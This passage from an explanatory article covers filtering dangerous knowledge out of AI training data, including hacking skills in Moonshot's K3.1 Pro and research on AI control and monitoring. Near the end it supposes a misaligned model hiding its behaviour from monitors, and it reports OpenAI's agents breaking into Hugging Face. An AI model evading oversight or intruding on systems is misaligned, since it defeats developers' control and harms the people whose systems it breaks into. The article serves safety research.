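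### Attackers and defenders use the same skills

Hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming that Roland and colleagues' model still predicted security papers fairly well without its cybersecurity module. A broader filter could remove more hacking knowledge, but it would start to damage programming ability, one of the main reasons customers buy these models.

The removal does not seem to have seriously damaged K3.1 Pro's programming ability. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though these too are Moonshot AI's own figures. Measuring the removal's effect on programming would require comparing K3.1 Pro's score with that of the version trained without the removal.

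Even a filter that left programming knowledge in would weaken security somewhat. The Indian Express reports Moonshot's argument that open-weight models help more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Defenders and attackers both have to recognise a flaw before they can act on it. Turning the flaw into a working attack often takes further steps, so a developer might try to filter out only the knowledge of those steps. This is probably the most promising way to narrow a cyber filter, but defenders also write attacks to prove that a flaw is serious, and the boundary would be hard to draw.

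### O'Brien's second thoughts

In October 2026, O'Brien wrote that he worried his own work had been too optimistic about filtering. *Deep Ignorance* had reported filtering's weaknesses but emphasized what filtering could do. He now thought the paper should have stressed that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models.

He feared that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. He thought open-weight models need a way to stop them both from learning dangerous subjects and from reasoning about those subjects when the prompt contains the information. Nobody knows how to do that yet. Strict filtering might work for a while, but he expected it to fail as models improve, and he urged developers to invest in research on tamper resistance.

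O'Brien gave Moonshot as an example of how a modest result can sound better than it is. News reports said the company had curbed its model's hacking ability. This was accurate in the sense that K3.1 Pro would have been even better at hacking without the removal, but it was still far better than the previous model, K3. A reader who saw only the headlines would probably have concluded that K3.1 Pro was less dangerous than K3.

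Not everyone shared his worry about overconfidence. One person replied that open-weight developers had said so little about filtering that it was hard to tell which companies he meant. Another had become more hopeful about filtering. O'Brien hadn't given up on it either. He had earlier compared it to monitoring a model's written reasoning, another simple idea that many people dismissed too quickly. He had also hoped to study how filtering changes with model size once his group had enough computing power.

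### Keeping models ignorant of their own safeguards

The objections are weaker when the filtered knowledge is about how developers test and monitor their models. Wei said he wouldn't rule out filtering research papers on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to evade its developers. Ordinary users seldom need a model to know this literature, so removing it should make the model less useful to them by a much smaller amount than removing biology would.

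Search is also less of an obstacle here, because to hide its behaviour from a monitor, a model would have to look up how the monitor works, and the developer might see the search.

New material keeps appearing, however. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and O'Brien pointed out that future models will train on detailed reports of the incident unless developers filter them out. He didn't know how much a misaligned model could learn from such reports. Safety researchers also use AI models in their work, and a model that had never read about the incident would be less useful for preventing the next one.
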